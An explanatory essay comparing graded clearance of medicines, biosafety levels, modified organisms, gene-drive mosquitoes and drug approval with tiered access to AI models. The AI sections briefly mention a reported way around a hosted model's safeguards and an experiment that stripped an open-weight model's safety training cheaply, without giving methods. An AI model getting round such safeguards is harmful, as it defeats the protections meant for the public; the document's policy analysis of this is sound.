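# Graded clearance of hazardous technologies: AI models compared with laboratories, drugs and nuclear material

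## What it means to clear a product in grades

Under graded clearance, an authority assigns a hazardous product to one of several tiers rather than simply allowing or banning it. The tier determines who may hold the product, where, and under what safeguards. Biological laboratories work at biosafety levels, new drugs pass through phases of trials, and nuclear material falls into categories that determine how heavily its holder must guard it. Some AI developers have applied the same idea to their models, including the American company Anthropic, which named its tiers AI Safety Levels.

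*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a government clears products for development, production and marketing through licences and certificates. In its simplest form, clearance is a yes-or-no decision rather than a graded one, and a product that passes is free of most limits from then on.

Medicines are a familiar example of graded clearance. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) describes three categories in its guidance for companies, *Medicines*. Anyone can buy a general sales list medicine in a supermarket or corner shop. A pharmacy medicine is usually kept off the open shelves, and customers can buy it only in a pharmacy with a pharmacist present. A prescription-only medicine requires a prescription from an authorised health professional. The category applies to the pack rather than the substance,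 so supermarkets can sell small packs of ibuprofen but only pharmacies can sell larger ones. A yes-or-no rule would push the regulator towards either letting supermarkets sell the large packs too or stopping people from buying ibuprofen for headaches.

### The parts of a graded regime

A graded regime has five parts: a property that somebody grades, a set of tiers, restrictions for each tier, a point at which somebody decides on clearance, and a rule for moving a product between tiers. In such a regime, clearance is permission to make, hold, use or sell a product under the restrictions of its tier.

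British medicines are graded roughly by how much harm a pack can do when no health professional is watching. The regulator can't measure this directly, so it uses proxies, such as how often people use the medicine wrongly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does much the same. Its *What criteria must drugs meet to be sold over the counter?* includes among its tests whether consumers can diagnose the condition themselves and whether the drug has a low potential for abuse. Any regulator that cares about future harm has to grade something it can observe now, so the grades are only as reliable as the link between what it observes and the harm.

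Regulators choose how many tiers to use. The United States mostly uses two for medicines (prescription and nonprescription), while Britain uses three. More tiers let regulators fit the controls more closely to each product, but also create more boundaries to argue over.

Restrictions can limit who may obtain a product (as prescriptions do), where it is sold, how much a pack contains or how it may be used. Many are forms of containment, meaning physical, technical or access barriers that keep a hazard from reaching people outside. These barriers range from mild, such as a pharmacist asking what a cough syrup is for, to strong, such as a sealed laboratory.

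The gate is the point at which somebody admits a product to a tier or refuses it. When a company asks the MHRA for a change much like one it has already granted, the agency decides quickly by reference to the earlier case. A request without a close precedent gets a fuller review, usually with an expert committee and sometimes with a 21-day public consultation. In the United States the head of the FDA decides, and the federal rule, eCFR's *Prescription-exemption procedure*, lets any interested person petition for a decision. It is not settled who should decide for AI models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) compares three options. Developers can assign the tiers themselves (self-classification), which is fast but has no independent check. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carries authority but is slow and coarse. An independent body can certify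 each assignment against published tests, as the paper recommends.

Downgrading a product, or moving it to a tier with fewer restrictions, normally requires the applicant to provide evidence. A British medicine can go on general sale only if the hazard to health, the risk of misuse and the need for special precautions are all small, and if wider sale would be convenient for the buyer. Similarly, an American prescription drug stays on prescription until the FDA exempts it. The FDA's *Prescription to Nonprescription Switch List* records such exemptions for Narcan, a nasal spray that reverses opioid overdoses, in March 2023 and for the contraceptive pill Opill that July.

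Tightening, the opposite move, puts a product in a more restricted tier or removes its clearance altogether, and it is rare for British medicines. A recent example is codeine linctus, an opioid cough syrup that pharmacies used to sell without a prescription. Recreational users were mixing it into a drink known as "Purple Drank". According to the agency's notice of February 2024, *Codeine linctus (codeine oral solutions)*, an advisory commission recommended prescription-only status in October 2022, a public consultation followed in the summer of 2023, and the change came about sixteen months after the advice. The agency then asked pharmacies to treat their existing stock as prescription-only to prevent stockpiling.

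### Tiers for danger and tiers for ignorance

A product can be in a restricted tier either because it is dangerous or because nobody yet knows whether it is.

A hazard ladder sorts things into tiers by how dangerous they are and assigns safeguards to each tier. Further study may show that something was put in the wrong tier, but study alone is no reason to expect a lower tier, because studying a poison does not make it less poisonous. An evidence ladder sorts products by how much is known about them and widens permitted use as they pass tests, so even a harmless product starts with narrow use.

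The preamble to the European Union's directive on releasing genetically modified organisms sets out a "step by step" principle. Developers reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, taking each step only if evaluation of the earlier ones indicates that they can. The economist Charles Manski proposes something similar for drugs in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*. In the present American system, as he describes it, the last large trials before approval usually enrol at most a few thousand people, while the patients who might benefit can number in the millions. The FDA then makes one decision, after which use is either almost unconstrained or zero. Manski would let the FDA grant licences to sell a limited quantity for a limited time while those trials are still running, and adjust the quantity as results arrive. Eichler and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptive licensing*, also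 object to this sudden change, in which the law presumes an experimental therapy to be fully vetted from the moment it is licensed.

A single regime can grade products by both hazard and evidence. British law makes a medicine prescription-only if it is dangerous without medical supervision even when used correctly, which is a hazard test, or if its activity or side effects need further investigation, which is an evidence test. Good studies could therefore lift the restriction on a medicine that failed only the evidence test, but may not change the status of one in the same tier that failed the hazard test. Toh and Jain also combine the two. They assign AI systems to tiers mainly by what the systems can do, but a system whose developer has not yet demonstrated its safety gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or goes provisionally into the next tier up.

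A developer can win wider use on an evidence ladder by testing the product more. On a hazard ladder, the developer has to make the product less dangerous, or else accept its tier and build better safeguards.

### The two errors

Reviewers can clear a harmful product or restrict a safe one, which statisticians call Type I and Type II errors. Manski points out that in drug approval, the second kind is harder to correct. If the FDA approves a bad drug, monitoring of patients may eventually expose the mistake, but if it refuses a good one, use of the drug stops, so no further data arrive and the mistake may be permanent.

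Tiers are supposed to soften both errors, since a harmful product in a middle tier reaches fewer people and a safe one still reaches some. Whether that is a real gain depends on the restrictions, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose a product is harmful with probability *p*. Clearing it fully, if it is harmful, costs *H*; refusing it, if it is safe, forgoes a benefit *B*. The expected loss is *pH* from full clearance and (1 − *p*)*B* from refusal. A middle tier that lets through a share *h* of the harm and a share *b* of the benefit has an expected loss of

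*phH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*B*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* = 0.2, *H* = 100 and *B* = 25. Full clearance and refusal then each lose 20 on average. A tier that halves both the harm and the benefit also loses 20, so it is no better than either. A tier that stops four fifths of the harm and keeps four fifths of the benefit loses only 8. The value of a restriction therefore depends on whether it limits harmful uses more than good ones. A pharmacist's questions plausibly do so, but a cap on quantity alone may not.

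Even a bare cap could help in two other ways. First, it limits the worst case. With the same numbers, clearing a fifth of full use loses 20 whichever way the truth turns out, while full clearance could lose 100 and refusal could lose 25. Manski argues for partial approval partly on this ground, judging a policy by its largest possible regret rather than its average. Second, a cap keeps some use going, and with it a supply of data that refusal would cut off, though the data help only if somebody collects them and acts on them.

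Governments face a version of the same choice when they decide whether to regulate at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with over 100 expert contributors, calls it the "evidence dilemma". Acting early on AI can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

### Model weights and hosted access

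A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Such software learns from an enormous body of text and other data, and can write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. California's law applies the term to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, counting any later retraining, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Computing power is a proxy for danger, as frequent misuse is for medicines. Toh and Jain warn that the link between computing power and capability changes as training methods become more efficient.

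Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through an app or a programming interface, which is called hosted access, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of openness, from a model that outsiders cannot use at all to one released with its code and data and no conditions, but for a regulator the important distinction is whether outsiders can download the weights.

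When a developer hosts its model, access can be withdrawn after it has been granted. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government later lifted the controls, and Fable 5 was back online on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

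No order could have done this to published weights. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has stored a copy keeps it, and the developer cannot make them install a fix. Users can also remove a model's safeguards at little cost. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Clearance tests of the original model therefore do not cover the altered versions that people may end up running.

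Open weights reverse Manski's asymmetry. Refusal tends to be the permanent error for drugs, but for open weights it is clearance, because a developer who holds a model back can keep testing it and publish it later. Published weights are also harder to withdraw than codeine linctus, since pharmacies could at least lock up their unsold bottles. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly calls for tools to trace harmful models already in circulation, as well as for prevention.

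There are also good arguments for open weights. They let researchers examine a model independently, let people adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and keep sensitive data on the user's own machine. They also protect users from a government that withdraws access wrongly. Anthropic maintained that the June order was a mistake, since other public models could find the same software flaws. The company is not a neutral judge, but if it was right, its customers lost the models for nearly three weeks over a minor risk, while people running downloaded weights would have kept their access. Hosted access is not perfectly revocable either, because someone may steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should release openly.

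Hosting also allows finer tiers of access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, and a small group of trusted partners gets Mythos 5, which has fewer, for defensive security work. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screen each request to Fable 5, and Anthropic set them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. After the June order, it added a classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than being refused outright.

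### What kinds of evidence there are

Mathematical models of staged approval help show whether grading works better than a plain yes or no, because they can identify the best policy if firms and regulators behave as assumed. Counts of drug approvals show how often regulators use the faster or more conditional routes, how long products stay on them and how many later fail, but not how the same drugs would have fared under a different rule.

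Natural experiments come closer to showing cause and effect. When a regulator moves a product to another tier, researchers can compare use and harm before and after the move, or with places where the tier stayed the same. But regulators choose which products to move, usually because something about them has already changed, so the move may not explain any difference researchers find.

Accident records show how containment fails in practice, but only when someone reports the failure. When the MHRA tightened the rules on codeine linctus, a cough syrup, it had only three case reports of addiction specifically to the syrup, and it thought significant under-reporting was likely. Annual deaths involving codeine, excluding products that combine it with another drug such as paracetamol, had risen from 88 in 2011 to 200 in 2021, but the agency could not tell how many the syrup had caused. Covert tests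 avoid this problem because investigators pose as unqualified buyers and see directly whether the controls stop them, though usually in a small number of attempts. The first graded releases of AI models are the most direct evidence on AI, but they are few and recent, and much of what is known about them comes from the companies that made the models.

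## The rules for laboratories and modified organisms

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have published a joint manual on laboratory safety since 1984. The current edition, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, defines four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4. Each higher level keeps the requirements of the one below and adds more for how staff work, their equipment and the building.

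### The four biosafety levels

BSL-1 is for microbes that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults, such as strains of the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* that cannot form spores. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, lists these strains in the lowest risk group. People can work with them on an open bench. Under UNC-Chapel Hill's *Biological Safety Manual*, the room needs little more than a door, a hand-washing sink and easily cleaned surfaces. Staff wear laboratory coats and may not eat at the bench or pipette by mouth.

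BSL-2 is for moderate-risk microbes that cause human disease, such as *Bordetella pertussis*, the bacterium behind whooping cough. The laboratory restricts entry during work, and staff receive medical surveillance where appropriate and are offered any available vaccine. They use a biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that filters its exhaust air, for procedures likely to cause splashes or an aerosol (a mist of particles small enough to breathe in). ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from the US health department, also lists self-closing doors that lock, eyewash stations and access to a way of decontaminating waste, such as an autoclave (a steam steriliser) or an incinerator.

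BSL-3 is for microbes that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled. Cultures of *Brucella*, which causes a long-lasting fever that people usually catch from livestock, require it. Staff open live material only inside a cabinet, and wear respirators if the risk assessment calls for them. Much of the extra protection is in the building. *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), from ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals, lists two self-closing doors in a row, a hands-free sink near the exit and ducted ventilation that draws air into the laboratory, so that any leak lets air in, not out. The facility also needs a performance test every year.

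BSL-4 is for microbes that spread through the air in a laboratory and cause diseases that are often fatal and have no vaccine or treatment. Florida State University's *BSL-4* gives Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, as an example. Staff change clothes on the way in, shower on the way out and inspect the life-support and main containment systems every day. In one type of laboratory they wear air-supplied full-body suits, and in the other they keep the microbe inside a sealed cabinet. The walls, floor and ceiling form an airtight shell, and staff enter through airlocks.

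These levels depend on more than how contagious or deadly a microbe is. According to CDC's *Agent Summary Statements*, whooping cough can infect close to 90% of susceptible contacts, while *Brucella* kills fewer than 1% of the people it infects, yet *Brucella* cultures need the higher level. Vaccines probably explain part of the difference, since several exist for whooping cough and none is licensed for people against *Brucella*. *Brucella* is also a frequent cause of laboratory infections. The levels seem to reflect the danger to laboratory workers better than the danger of an epidemic.

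Biosafety levels are mostly based on hazard, but a microbe can also be placed at the top level, BSL-4, because too little is known about it. This applies to microbes that are closely related to known BSL-4 microbes and have an unknown risk of transmission. Florida State University notes that once there are sufficient data, work with such a microbe may continue at BSL-4 or move to a lower level.

### The organism and the work

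Risk groups and biosafety levels both run from 1 to 4 and are easy to confuse. A risk group ranks an organism by how much harm it can do to people, while a biosafety level describes the containment for a particular piece of work. The numbers often match, but the right level for one organism varies with the procedure, the volume and the concentration, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager.

The biosafety level CDC recommends for work with the anthrax bacterium varies with the chance that somebody will breathe it in. When a hospital laboratory tests a feverish patient's blood, CDC recommends BSL-2 for the first attempt to grow bacteria from it. If the result looks like anthrax, the recommendation rises to BSL-3 for any further culture. CDC recommends BSL-3 from the start for a suspicious powder from a contaminated building, since anthrax spores are most dangerous when inhaled, and for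 growing the bacterium in production quantities. For studies of infected laboratory mice, it recommends only the animal version of BSL-2.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive put the virus that causes COVID-19 in Hazard Group 3 ("hazard group" is the British term for a risk group) in *The Approved List of biological agents* (2021). But it also issued guidance on which types of work with the virus could go ahead at Containment Level 2.

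CDC warns that its recommendations for each organism are only a starting point, because they cannot fully account for the size of a sample or for a strain that has become more virulent or resistant to antibiotics. A laboratory therefore has to reconsider its precautions whenever it changes what it does with a bacterium, whereas a pack of ibuprofen has the same legal category in every British shop.

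### Why WHO dropped the fixed match

Many laboratories inferred the biosafety level directly from an organism's risk group. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) dropped that link. Earlier editions had served as a de facto global standard since 1983. Every laboratory now starts with core requirements, such as good technique, training and waste treatment, and adds "heightened control measures" if a risk assessment finds that too much risk remains. The manual keeps a separate set of maximum containment measures for the most dangerous work.

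The main change is in the middle tier. A laboratory that needs one part of BSL-3 is supposed to have the rest, whereas WHO's heightened measures are closer to a list of options, from which a laboratory chooses those that address the risk it has found.

WHO (2021) gave two main reasons when it announced the manual. The first was that laboratories used to diagnose many infections by growing the microbe, which increases the hazard, but now often use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies and detects the microbe's genetic material. WHO gave the example of COVID-19, for which people ran rapid tests outside laboratories, while growing the virus called for heightened measures. The second was that WHO wanted laboratories to make better use of limited resources, which it hoped would widen access to testing and research across all countries. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the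 World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* likewise describes the aim as proportionate safeguards that a laboratory can sustain.

A small hospital might test for a Risk Group 3 bacterium by PCR and kill the bacteria in the first step. A fixed match between risk group and biosafety level would require it to install and maintain BSL-3 ventilation or stop testing. Under the new approach, it might need only a good biosafety cabinet and careful staff, and patients would still get a diagnosis.

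Published objections to the change are hard to find, but it has drawbacks. An inspector can check fairly quickly whether a laboratory has two self-closing doors and inward airflow. Checking whether a laboratory was right to decide that it did not need them is harder, because the inspector has to follow the whole risk assessment. The approach also relies most on judgement in places that may have the fewest trained people to exercise it. WHO responds by putting more weight on staff competence, which is sensible, but competence is also harder to inspect than a laboratory's physical features.

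The American manual compromises by keeping the four levels while making risk assessment of each protocol its core principle. An American laboratory therefore starts with a standard package but can depart from the usual level.

### Modified organisms in Europe

European Union law distinguishes between containing a genetically modified organism, testing it in a field trial and putting it on the market. *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) governs "contained use", which means work behind barriers that limit the organism's contact with the outside world. EPA Ireland's *Contained use of GMOs* explains that the directive covers only micro-organisms, a term that includes viruses and plant or animal cells in culture. Ireland extended its own rules to whole plants and animals.

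Anyone who wants to do the work must assess its risks and assign it to one of four classes, from class 1 (no or negligible risk) to class 4 (high risk). Each class corresponds to a level of containment. If the right class is in doubt, the user must apply the stricter safeguards unless the authority accepts evidence for weaker ones. The Belgian Biosafety Server's *EU Regulatory Framework* notes that riskier work also requires more paperwork. Once a laboratory has notified the authority of its premises, it can start further class 1 work without asking again, but it needs prior consent for class 3 or 4 work.

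Contained use is therefore graded by hazard, and a modified microbe can stay in class 1 indefinitely. Release outside containment falls under the European Union's 2001 directive on deliberate release, which follows a step-by-step principle, with each step depending on evidence from earlier ones. The directive's preamble describes release at the research stage as a necessary step for most new products. It also rules out the sale of any organism without satisfactory field tests in the ecosystems that its use could affect. A national authority can consent to a field trial on its own territory, but sale requires a procedure that also involves the other member states, since the product can then cross their borders.

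Small field trials, like small drug trials, reveal little about rare or slow effects. If a modified crop harmed an insect population only after ten years of wide planting, a few seasons on a few plots would probably not show it. Expanding trials step by step limits the damage from problems that appear early, but does much less about problems that appear only at scale.

In 2026 the EU exempted some plants from most of this route. New genomic techniques (NGTs) are methods, chiefly gene editing, that change an organism's genome at chosen places. The regulation divides NGT plants into two categories. Category 1 plants have limited changes that conventional breeding could have produced. Once a national authority has verified this, the law treats them like ordinary plants and requires no risk assessment. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and, as the European Commission explains, still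 need a risk assessment, authorisation and labelling. Wikifarmer's *EU adopts new genomic technique rules, splitting gene-edited plants into two categories* adds that member states can ban the cultivation of category 2 plants but not of category 1 plants, and that Parliament insisted on restricting category 1 status for herbicide-tolerant plants.

Lawyers at Osborne Clarke describe this as a move from regulating how breeders made a plant to regulating its final genetic make-up. It also places a whole group of plants under lighter rules at once. A developer who wants category 1 status has to show that the plant resembles what breeders could have made conventionally, but does not have to show by experiment that it is safe. This is reasonable if conventional breeding is a good benchmark for safety, but similarity is still a proxy, and a small genetic change can sometimes have a large effect.

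Critics object mainly to what happens after plants are cleared. Luigi Tozzi of the campaign group Safe Food Advocacy Europe complained of "invisible and undetectable NGT plants" with no labelling or traceability, as AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) reported. This is slightly overstated, because seed for category 1 plants must carry a label and a public database will list the varieties. But the food sold to shoppers will not be labelled, so any problem would be harder to trace than one from a labelled product.

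*EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants* (Brunton, 2026) reports that the European Parliament approved the regulation on 17 June 2026 and that it entered into force on 16 July. Most of it will apply only after two years. The European Commission has until 17 July 2028 to adopt the detailed rules, and took comments on them until 28 September 2026. In the meantime, gene-edited plants generally remain under the older law on modified organisms.

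### Four phases for modified mosquitoes

Researchers hope to fight malaria by releasing mosquitoes with genes that shrink the mosquito population or stop it from carrying the parasite. A field trial of these mosquitoes is harder to contain than a crop trial, because they fly and breed with wild mosquitoes. WHO's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) addresses this by combining laboratory containment with phases like those of a drug trial.

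In phase 1, researchers study the mosquitoes in the laboratory and in small indoor cages. If the insects have the desired traits, researchers move them in phase 2 to large outdoor cages or to a place where geography limits their spread, according to GeneConvene's *What is the WHO recommended phased testing pathway for genetically modified mosquitoes?* In phase 3, researchers make progressively larger open releases and can measure the effect on mosquitoes and eventually on disease. Phase 4 is wide use, with continued monitoring for safety and loss of effect.

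Volunteers in a drug trial can refuse the drug or stop taking it, but villagers cannot avoid modified mosquitoes released where they live. Consent therefore has to come from the community and its government, and one person's refusal cannot be decisive as it is in a clinic.

Phasing also assumes that a small release stays small, which may be false for a gene drive. Normally a parent with one copy of a gene passes it to about half its offspring. A gene drive raises that share, in the ideal case to all of them. If a fraction *q* of the gene copies in a population carry an ideal drive, and the insects mate at random, the fraction in the next generation is

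1 − (1 − *q*)²,

because a parent fails to pass on the drive only if neither of its own two copies has it. Starting from one copy in a thousand, the drive would reach about 64% after ten generations and 98% after twelve. Real drives do worse, since they can weaken the insects or meet resistant genes, but the calculation explains why researchers cannot control exposure just by releasing fewer insects. An earlier WHO text, *Guidance framework for testing of genetically modified mosquitoes*, accordingly stated that testing of gene drives should begin under physical confinement. As with published AI weights, the decision that matters is the first release, and the later steps may happen without anybody taking them.

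### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a non-profit research consortium, had been working towards a gene drive in stages, starting with simpler modified mosquitoes. Burkina Faso was an obvious place to test them. It has over 12 million malaria cases and nearly 30,000 deaths a year, according to Springer Nature Communities' *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*, an account of an earlier release there.

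The next step was a male mosquito whose offspring are almost all male. Only females bite, so a population with fewer of them should spread less malaria and produce fewer young. These males carried no gene drive. Target Malaria reports that the national biosafety and environmental agencies responded favourably in July 2025, that a health research ethics committee approved the work and that the communities at the field sites agreed. *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025) reports that the team released about 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan on 11 August.

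A week later the authorities sealed the project's mosquito facilities. The research ministry then announced that all of Target Malaria's activities in the country had stopped and that the remaining samples would be destroyed, the news agency APAnews reported. A coalition of local campaigners had strongly criticised the release, but the ministry gave no reason for its decision, Patinvoh (2025) noted in *Burkina*.

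Whatever the motive, the project lost its clearance after passing the formal reviews, without any public finding that the mosquitoes had done harm. Burkina Faso acted within seven days, whereas Britain took sixteen months over codeine linctus, and it probably lost most of what researchers could have learned from the release. An evidence ladder works only if the authorities let tests finish or stop them for reasons the next applicant can learn from. But a government also needs the power to stop a release quickly, and here it could do so while the mosquitoes were still few and had no gene drive to spread their genes.

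### Who classifies and who inspects

Public bodies usually classify the organisms. NIH assigns risk groups in the United States, and the Health and Safety Executive keeps the British list. The laboratory's institution then usually classifies the work. At Berkeley Lab, managers and researchers set the biosafety level, and a committee oversees them. According to Lab Manager, the institution's biosafety committee decides when the level should differ from the risk group.

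Institutions often inspect themselves as well. Montana State University's biosafety officer checks its laboratories against CDC's guidelines and corrects any deficiencies. In the slides *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, Potts, an official in charge of managing biological risk, writes that "there are no BMBL police" to enforce CDC's manual, which the agency describes as advisory rather than regulatory.

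There is a good case for this much self-classification. Researchers know their procedures better than any official does, and they have a personal reason to be careful because they would usually be the first to fall ill. That reason is weaker where the main danger is to people outside the building. A committee of colleagues may also find it awkward to hold up a project that brings the institution money.

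The United States has stricter rules for a list of "select agents", which includes the anthrax bacterium and three species of *Brucella*. A laboratory must register with CDC or the US Department of Agriculture before it possesses, uses, stores or transfers any of them. This duty depends on the organism, not the biosafety level, so it applies to the anthrax bacterium even when the work needs only BSL-2. The whooping cough bacterium is not on the list, so a laboratory can grow it at BSL-2 without this registration.

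Under the European rules for contained use, the degree of outside control depends on the risk class of the work. The user always proposes the class, but higher-risk classes require the authority's consent. The weakness is that a user may wrongly put class 3 work in class 1. The authority may then receive no notice of the project and would have to discover the mistake through an inspection.

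## The rules for drugs

A microbe can stay at the same biosafety level for as long as anyone studies it, but a company that wants to put a drug on general sale must first pass through a series of narrower clearances under American law. Suppose a company has developed a tablet for a disease that slowly destroys the kidneys, so that many patients need dialysis after ten or twenty years.

### From animal tests to the pharmacy

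The company tests the tablet on animals and then sends the FDA an investigational new drug application (IND). This contains the animal results, a description of how the company makes the tablet and a plan for the first human trial. It also includes data from any earlier research in people and information about the investigator. The trial may start after 30 days unless the FDA orders a "clinical hold", which it can do if the risk looks unreasonable. An ethics committee must also approve the trial, and each volunteer must consent.

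In September 2026 the agency opened a pilot scheme to make holds rarer. A company in the scheme works with a research institution and submits parts of its application as they are ready, so reviewers can spot problems before the 30 days begin. Competition is part of the motive. The FDA (2026) complained that companies complete the same trials much faster in China and Australia.

Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people, most of them healthy, and tests what dose people can tolerate and how the body handles the drug. Volunteers start well below the dose that harmed animals, and staff watch them closely as the dose rises. A dose that animals tolerate can still harm people. In London in 2006, six men suffered organ failure within hours of receiving an experimental antibody, TGN1412, at about one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated, though all six survived. European regulators afterwards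 advised researchers to dose one volunteer first and wait before dosing the others.

Phase 2 gives the tablet to up to several hundred patients for early evidence of whether it works and at what dose. Phase 3 then tests whether it works, typically in 300 to 3,000 participants, according to RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations*, a textbook from an association of regulatory professionals. Researchers usually assign patients at random to the tablet or to a comparison treatment, often a placebo, and keep both patients and doctors from knowing who got which.

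Each phase is a restricted clearance. The company may supply the tablet only to people in the trial, at the doses in the plan and under the supervision of named investigators. It may not promote the tablet as safe or effective, and the FDA can put the trial on hold at any time. Seriously ill patients who cannot join a trial can sometimes get the drug through a separate permission called expanded access.

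The number of participants limits which side effects each phase can reveal. If a side effect affects a share *r* of users, the chance that *n* people take the drug without a case is (1 − *r*)^*n*. A side effect that affects 1 person in 100 has about a 60% chance of going unseen among 50 volunteers in phase 1, but only a 5% chance among 300 patients in phase 2. One that affects 1 in 10,000 has a 74% chance of going unseen even among 3,000 people. If a million patients then took the drug, about 100 would suffer it.

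After phase 3, the company applies to sell the tablet. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within about a year, or eight months for those it gives priority. The company must supply "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which the law defines as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works as its label claims. *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft FDA guidance document for companies, says this evidence is necessary but not sufficient for approval. The drug's benefits must also outweigh its risks, and a riskier drug may need a larger or more certain benefit.

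Approval removes most of the limits at once. Any doctor may now prescribe the tablet, even for a disease it has never been tested on, although the company may not advertise it for that purpose. The company must report serious and unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days of learning of them. Doctors and patients can also report side effects, and the agency can require further studies, often called phase 4. This monitoring is the main way to find side effects that the trials were too small to show.

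### Approval before the evidence is complete

A trial that waited to see whose kidneys failed could last many years. The company could instead measure protein in the urine, which tends to fall within months if the kidneys are doing better. Urine protein is a surrogate endpoint, a measure that is supposed to predict how patients will feel, function or survive but does not show it directly. Under accelerated approval, which dates from 1992, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition if the drug offers a meaningful advantage over existing treatments and improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The agency has accepted urine protein in this way for IgA nephropathy, a kidney disease much like the one in the example. The company must then usually run a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit.

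Some surrogates have worked well. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, cite imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 on the basis of blood counts. National cancer data later showed that mortality fell dramatically as doctors adopted it. But in the late 1980s, a trial tested two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, which was reasonably expected to prevent deaths. More than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on placebo.

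Accelerated approval requires the company to run a confirmatory trial but barely restricts use of the drug. Quantity is not capped, and doctors can prescribe the drug much like any other. The company therefore earns money before it has finished the trial, and has less reason to hurry. The trial may also become harder to run, because patients who can get the drug from their own doctor have little reason to risk getting a placebo.

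The European Union's conditional marketing authorisation deals with this partly by expiring after one year, under rules from 2006. To get it, the company must show that the benefits outweigh the risks, that it can probably supply the missing data, that the drug meets an unmet medical need and that having the drug now is worth the risk of incomplete evidence. The company must apply for renewal every year and report on the outstanding studies, although the drug stays on sale while regulators consider the application. Once the data are complete, the company can receive a standard authorisation.

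Japan goes further for regenerative products, such as treatments made from living cells. Since 2014 it has been able to approve them for up to seven years once the data support their safety and suggest they are likely to work. The company must apply again before the term ends or lose the approval. One of the first was HeartSheet, a patch of a patient's own muscle cells for severe heart failure, which Japan approved in 2015 after a trial in seven patients. In 2024 a health ministry panel advised against full approval because the follow-up data had not shown that it worked. The time limit forced a decision, but by then patients had been receiving the treatment commercially for years.

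The FDA can also restrict who handles a drug after approval, through a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS). The restrictions on thalidomide were an early model. The drug had caused severe birth defects around 1960, and the FDA approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy. Only registered doctors could prescribe it and only registered pharmacies could dispense it, for at most 28 days at a time, and women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA general powers to require such programmes. Some mainly inform patients or doctors, while stricter ones can confine a drug to certain hospitals or require a laboratory test before each supply. A REMS is closer to a hazard ladder than accelerated approval is, because thalidomide's danger to a foetus is well known.

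### How the FDA withdraws a drug

The FDA must normally give notice and offer a hearing before it withdraws an ordinary approval against a company's wishes. If a drug is an imminent danger to public health, the health secretary can suspend its approval before the hearing. In practice, many companies withdraw a drug once the agency asks.

The FDA has wider grounds for withdrawing a drug that received accelerated approval. It can do so if the confirmatory trial fails to show a benefit or if the company does not pursue the trial with "due diligence", so it does not have to prove that the drug is harmful or useless. But the procedure used to be slow. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. A confirmatory trial in about 1,700 women failed in 2019. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, the company contested it,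 and a hearing took place two years later. The final order came in April 2023, when Makena had been on sale for twelve years.

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, which should help with recruitment. The FDA must set conditions for the trial, such as enrolment targets and deadlines, by the date of approval, and the company must report progress about every six months. Failing to pursue the trial diligently is now an offence. Congress also replaced the formal hearing for withdrawals with a quicker procedure. The company receives an explanation, can meet the commissioner or a delegate, and can appeal in writing. The public can comment, and the company can ask for an advisory committee if none has considered the matter.

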